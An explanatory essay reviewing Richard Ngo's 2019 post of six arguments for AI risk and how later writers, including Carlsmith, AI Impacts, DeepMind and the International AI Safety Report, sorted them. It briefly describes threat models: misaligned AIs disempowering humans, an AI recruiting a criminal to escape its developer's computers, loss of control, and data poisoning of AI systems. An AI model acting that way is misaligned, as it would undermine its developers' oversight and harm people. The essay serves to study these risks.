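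**Stable totalitarianism.** Leaders could use AI to manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, or to automate surveillance and enforcement so thoroughly that nobody could remove them. This risk grows as alignment improves because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't reliably obey. They think developers could in principle avoid this trade-off by aligning an AGI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, not just its operators.

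The case for this strand is still mostly theoretical, and history gives some reason for doubt. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, noted that apart from the major religions, very few human choices have stayed fixed for even hundreds of years. This makes a permanent tyranny seem less likely, but it also makes it less likely that a good constitution would last a million years. However, past tyrants needed soldiers and police, who could change sides. In Ngo's scenario the tyrant has automated those jobs, so the fall of earlier regimes is weaker evidence than it seems.

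**Large projects with hidden bugs.** People might put an AI in charge of cooling the climate or colonising the galaxy without checking it properly, and a software or hardware fault could then cause an accidental catastrophe.

Even important, closely studied software seems to contain many undiscovered faults. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Horne said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. These vulnerabilities are mostly weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, rather than faults that would make a system fail by itself, so they support Ngo's worry only indirectly.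 They also show that AI can help remove faults. But developers can keep patching Linux for as long as people use it, whereas the operators of a climate project might not get a second chance.

People could also use AIs to attack critical infrastructure, including the AIs that run large projects. Besides exploiting ordinary security holes, attackers might feed an AI inputs designed to fool it or plant misleading examples in its training data.

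The ordinary kind of attack is already increasing. Early in November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security testers had built to probe their clients' defences. The agency stressed that the weaknesses were old and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

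The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and in December it announced a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. This strand is the best supported of the four, because people are already doing what Ngo described. The rise in break-ins at poorly defended organisations shows that a technology can increase harm without giving attackers new ideas, but Ngo's claim was about catastrophe, which is far more serious.

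### The line between human safety and misuse

Dai questioned whether human safety and misuse were separate arguments, since both seemed to arise because humans aren't safe agents. If an AI destroyed the world by carelessly trying out a new technology, researchers would call it an AI safety failure, so Dai thought it natural to call the same mistake by a human a human safety failure.

Another commenter distinguished misuse from the human safety problem, and Ngo endorsed the distinction. Misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone becomes careless or malevolent when given enough power and a strange enough situation.

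As a test case, Ngo imagined a world ruled by a few especially wise and kind people, with an AGI that understands and obeys their practical commands but can't help them with ethics. Ngo thought the argument from misuse would no longer apply to this world, but the human safety problem would, because nobody knows of a form of government or a human psychology that is very likely to work well in the long term. Dai accepted the distinction but preferred to call the two short-term and long-term human safety problems.

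The test works for deliberate misuse, but not for everything Ngo put under that heading. Wise rulers would presumably test a climate project more carefully than most governments, but its software could still have bugs. Ngo also suggested that a single world authority with mass surveillance could probably solve the problem of misuse. That might stop a terrorist from building a virus, but it would also give the authority much of what it needed to create a permanent tyranny, which is another of the dangers in the argument.

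### Large impacts

The weak version of the argument from large impacts, that a change as big as the industrial revolution is worth trying to steer, doesn't depend on any particular disaster. Ngo took the comparison from a talk by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had used it to make the sceptical point that an event can matter enormously without anyone being able to improve how it turns out. An Englishman in 1780 might have known that industry would transform the world, but it is hard to say what he could have done to make the present day foreseeably better. So the argument also needs the premise that people can influence the long-term effects of AI in a direction they have good reason to think is better.

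Garfinkel returned to this in a podcast interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He suggested that someone in the 1700s might have tried to spread new technology faster, or to help a better-governed country take the lead. But two centuries later Britain's dominance had faded quite a bit, so even choosing the leading country might not have had a lasting effect. People can also start too early. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks couldn't have done much to influence the electricity grid.

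His interviewer, Howie Lempel, gave a more hopeful example. In the 1970s, scientists met to agree on ethical rules for genetic engineering, well before it had large effects. Some of those rules have lasted, although others are out of date and don't cover experiments that many people now find dangerous. This shows that early work can shape how people handle a technology, even if it is hard to tell how much good the rules did.

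Ngo guessed that people would have more influence over AI than over the industrial revolution. He expected AI to develop faster, so power would be more concentrated during the transition and AI's effects would be easier to steer. This is plausible, since persuading three governments is easier than persuading ten thousand factory owners. But it mainly helps those whom the few people in charge will listen to. A fast transition also gives everyone less time to work out what to ask for, and concentrated power is also one of the dangers on Ngo's list.

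AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) raises a more basic difficulty. It isn't clear what counts as one development. Advanced AI might be one, but so might modern science, or a single improvement to an algorithm. Grouping more things together makes a development look larger, so AI may seem especially important partly because of how broadly people define it. It is also unclear what "large" means without a comparison. People could compare a future with AI to one without it, or to one that stays like the present forever, but neither alternative is likely. And it isn't obvious why the size of that difference should indicate how valuable it is to influence AI.

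The argument still has some use despite these objections. AI Impacts grants that the size of an issue is a good reason not to spend half an hour choosing a flavour of jam instead. Size helps much less in choosing between work on AI and work on better political institutions, since both are vaguely big and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny. To make that choice, people also have to estimate how much difference they could make. If the stakes in AI are ten times as high as in another cause, but a donor is only a twentieth as likely to change the outcome, the other cause is twice as good a use of her money.

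## What the number of arguments shows, and how later writers sorted them

Ngo ended the 2019 post by taking the spread of its six arguments for one conclusion as weak evidence against their quality. More arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but he thought quality mattered much more than quantity, because people can easily invent weak arguments and one strong argument outweighs them all. He also worried that if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe, especially if their social group cares about the belief.

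Having many reasons, however, is different from changing them. Someone who leaves a job over the pay, the commute and the boss may have had all three complaints for years. It is more suspicious if she complains about the pay, gets a raise, and then starts complaining about the commute.

### Many reasons at once

Ngo defended having many reasons with an example he credited to Beth Barnes, who had commented on his draft. In the 1930s, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, some people might have worried that a government would use one deliberately, and others that one would go off by accident. They might also have had fears that seem silly now only because we know what happened. Their reasons could have varied as much as those of AI safety advocates, and they would still have been right to worry.

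The example shows that a sound concern can come with a jumble of reasons, but Barnes chose a case in which the worriers were right, so it doesn't show that the jumble is a good sign. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* points out that people were also suspicious of railways and vaccines, which turned out to be hugely beneficial.

Shah traced the variety of arguments to a broad worry that AI will have large effects and nobody has a strong account of why they will be good. New technologies are hard to predict, so people who try to make this worry specific will come up with different scenarios. If that is right, we learn very little from the number of scenarios, and refuting one or inventing another barely affects the case for the broad worry. The case for the importance of AI safety then rests mostly on the argument from large impacts, which is a poor guide to what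 anyone should work on.

### Adding the arguments up

Adding up the risks from each argument assumes that the arguments describe independent routes to catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of Ngo's arguments do, and that each route has a 5% chance of happening. (The argument from large impacts is left out because it doesn't describe a particular route.) The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%.

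Ngo later merged the first three arguments into one. If they describe a single route with a 5% chance, only three routes remain, and the total is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Counting that route three times would then account for more than a third of the original total. The merged route might deserve more than 5% because three good arguments support it, but that depends on whether the arguments would fail together. In 2024, AI Impacts similarly warned that some of the arguments on its own list use different concepts to reason about the same path to the same disaster.

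Different routes can still share a premise. All five need somebody to build very capable AI. Suppose each 5% comes from a 50% chance that people build it and a 10% chance of that catastrophe if they do. The total for five routes is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 20% instead of 23%. According to 80,000 Hours, AIs that already have crucial jobs in the economy will find it easier to gather the resources to disempower people. Automated research could also produce new weapons faster than people can build defences. So rapid automation would also make several catastrophes more likely at once.

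Reducing one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. In the earlier example of three independent routes, a technique might cut the risk from misaligned AI from 5% to 2% but raise the risk from misuse from 5% to 7%. The total risk would fall only from about 14% to about 13%. A researcher who looked only at misalignment would think the technique had reduced the total by three percentage points instead of about one.

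### Whether the reasons had changed

Dai thought Ngo's suspicion was unfair to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who had been involved from the start. Many of the supposedly newer arguments had appeared in early discussions, but perhaps people hadn't written them up clearly or given them as much emphasis. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which reflects concern about the human safety problem. Early writers also wanted a single power in charge of the world partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly, a concern close to the argument about prosaic alignment.

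Ngo apologised, said he had meant to assess the field as a whole, and promised to rewrite the passage. He then listed four changes that he thought had taken place over the previous decade:

1. Researchers worried more about target loading and inner optimisers.
2. They talked less about AIs improving themselves and more about what would happen as computing power grew. More of them expected gradual progress.
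3. They considered prosaic alignment more important and easier to work on.
4. They had seriously criticised the idea that an AGI must be an insatiable maximiser because rational agents have consistent preferences.

Ngo suggested three explanations for the shift in the arguments. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because readers had misunderstood the original proponents, who had perhaps also overemphasized some of their beliefs. Ngo expected a mixture of these, and thought the first two would count weakly against the importance of AI safety.

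One commenter favoured the third explanation, at least for the second change, because successes in narrow AI had made it easier to believe that people could build a superintelligence directly. The commenter argued that if taking over the world requires five mental abilities rather than five hundred, nobody needs to assume that an AI will do most of the work of improving itself.

Another commenter replied that even an important field would have some newcomers with new ideas and some changes of mind, and that these would count against the field only if there were more of them than an important field should have. Ngo disagreed. He had found more changes than he expected, and he thought this should lower his confidence a little, perhaps from seeing the original arguments as "absolutely incredible" to seeing them as "very very good".

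Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, helps to settle this. We need to know how likely the changes are if the concern is sound, and how likely they are if it isn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reasons shift 60% of the time when a concern is sound and 80% of the time when it is not. Someone who was 50% confident should now believe

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.7,

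or about 43%. Someone who started at 90% would fall only to about 87%. This is weak evidence, as Ngo said.

But if we swap the two figures, the 50% belief rises to 57%. The swap isn't absurd, because deep learning transformed AI during that decade, and researchers who never changed their arguments would have been ignoring the machines people were building. So why the reasons changed matters more than how many did. The fourth change is mildly reassuring, since people who only want to defend a conclusion don't usually criticise their own best-known argument for it. It would be more reassuring if some of them had also become less worried.

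### Writers who used the post

Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute's Governance of AI Programme, wrote an essay in February 2019 about how the arguments had changed, and published it in May. He thanked Ngo, Shah, Drexler and others for help with earlier versions, and credited many of the ideas to Garfinkel. Ngo reposted the essay with Adamczewski's permission. Adamczewski's way of sorting the arguments differs from Ngo's, and although the two writers clearly knew each other's thinking, this doesn't show that he took it from Ngo's post.

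Adamczewski started from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combined a concern about alignment with the assumption that AI would make a sudden jump in ability. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one AI could overpower all the others. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace dropped the jump but kept the concern about alignment. Others described risks unrelated to alignment: misuse, war between great powers, and value erosion. Adamczewski thought these risks were rarely existential. His scheme is more useful than Ngo's for working out which arguments still hold without a particular premise.

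War and value erosion don't have their own headings in Ngo's list. AI might make war more likely if, for example, better undersea sensors made a country fear losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, described value erosion in a 2020 essay as a general form of the fear that developers in a race will neglect safety. If privacy or equality makes a country or company less competitive, those who sacrifice it gain an advantage. In the long run, countries, companies or AIs with bad values could spread and make those values permanent. Unlike value drift, value erosion doesn't require anyone's values to change, because people who keep their values can lose to competitors who don't share them.

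One commenter objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and thought the real problem was that unsafe AI harms people who never bought it. Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer, and maybe of the world, not of the customer. He measured competitive pressure by how much a competitor's chance of winning rises with extra effort. A laboratory two years ahead of its rivals loses almost nothing by spending a month on safety tests, but one that is level with a rival may lose the race by doing so. Competitors may also accept great danger to themselves to keep up. This argument is convincing for a race with one large prize, but less so for ordinary markets, where several companies can make money at once and customers can reward the careful ones.

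*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites Ngo's post in a footnote listing Ngo, Adamczewski and Garfinkel among those who suggest that the arguments about misaligned AI have shifted. Carlsmith saw some shifting but thought the basic thrust had been "pretty constant", at least for Carlsmith and various acquaintances. That thrust was that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reasons to disempower humans.

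This supports the idea that much of the change was in emphasis. But a thrust described so broadly could stay the same through almost any change in its premises. The same report explains that it puts less weight than some earlier work on very fast progress and on AIs that improve themselves, and that it tries not to rely on utility maximisation. Those are two of the changes on Ngo's list. So the conclusion stayed the same while some of the premises changed, as Ngo had noticed.

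AI Impacts borrowed from Ngo more openly. In its 2021 page on large impacts, it credits him with the name and quotes his argument in full, but treats the strong version, about the second most intelligent species, as a separate argument. Its 2024 *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, also lists the two separately among its ten arguments. It cites Ngo's 2019 post for large impacts and his 2020 report, among other works, for the second species argument.

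By then the argument had changed but kept its name. Ngo had argued that a very large change is worth trying to steer. In the 2024 list, the argument is that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts objects that the world's electricity supply also has a very large impact, yet nobody calls electricity producers an existential risk. That is a fair objection to the new argument, but not to Ngo's, which doesn't depend on large changes being dangerous. The list also includes Ngo as a probable endorser of the argument, with Young putting the chance at 80%, even though Ngo had said that he didn't necessarily endorse any of the six.

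Other entries only resemble Ngo's. "Catastrophic tools", about AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, is close to his point about weapons research, but the list cites other people for it. "Human non-alignment" sounds like the human safety problem but is mainly about people who disagree. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support the same policies today. Given unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build churches. Each might see the others' futures as a terrible loss, even if nobody's values had drifted.

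### Ngo's list beside two current schemes

A reader of the ten arguments complained that the list didn't explain how the types of risk differed in what people should do about them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks in just this way. They describe Google DeepMind's approach, and Dafoe is one of the coauthors. Their four areas are:

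- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets an AI to do harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** an AI does harm without knowing it. For example, it might overload a power line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AIs interact, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

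The areas overlap. For example, a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help it escape from its developer's computers. Shah and colleagues accept this and say their scheme is "not a categorization". For their definition of misalignment they cite a 2024 paper by Ngo and two coauthors, not the 2019 post. For structural risks they cite earlier work by Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions, it discusses active loss of control, in which AIs undermine human control. It distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions.

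The table shows where Ngo's arguments would fit. The matches are resemblances, and they don't imply that either group borrowed from him.

| Ngo's argument | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers | Misalignment | Active loss of control |
| Target loading | Misalignment | Active loss of control |
| Prosaic alignment | Partly misalignment, partly structural risks | Partly active and partly passive loss of control |
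| Human safety | No clear match; the locking-in of values, a structural risk, is closest | No clear match |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | Misuse, mistakes and structural risks | Mostly malicious use, with accidents under reliability |
| Large impacts | No match, because it isn't a particular kind of harm | No match, for the same reason |
| Not on Ngo's list | AI companions that displace human relationships; the treatment of conscious AIs | Lost jobs; weaker critical thinking |

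Target loading fits well, since both groups distinguish outer from inner misalignment, though under different names.

Tyranny doesn't fit neatly into Shah and colleagues' categories. Ngo put it under misuse, but they define misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent, which excludes a government that builds an AI to oppress people. They list permanent dictatorship under structural risks instead, although one person, the dictator, is clearly at fault.

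The human safety problem has almost disappeared from both schemes. Its near absence is understandable in a company's safety plan, because engineers can retrain a model but not its users. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper partly because dealing with them often requires new norms or institutions, as human safety does. The gap is harder to explain in a report for governments, which design institutions. It may be because Bengio and colleagues concentrate on risks for which they can gather evidence, and there is no evidence about how holding power for a billion years would change a person.

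They also include harms much smaller than those that concerned Ngo. In one study, doctors who had used AI to help with diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. This matters for health policy, but it wouldn't persuade many people to devote their careers to AI safety. Ngo's arguments were meant to inform that kind of decision.

Neither scheme includes the argument from large impacts, but 80,000 Hours builds its case around a similar idea. It mentions the second species argument as one it could have used, but instead argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields and transform society very quickly. From this it derives several dangers, including AIs with their own goals, small groups with unprecedented power, and easier access to weapons. Shah saw Ngo's list in a similar way in 2019, as one broad worry behind many specific ones.
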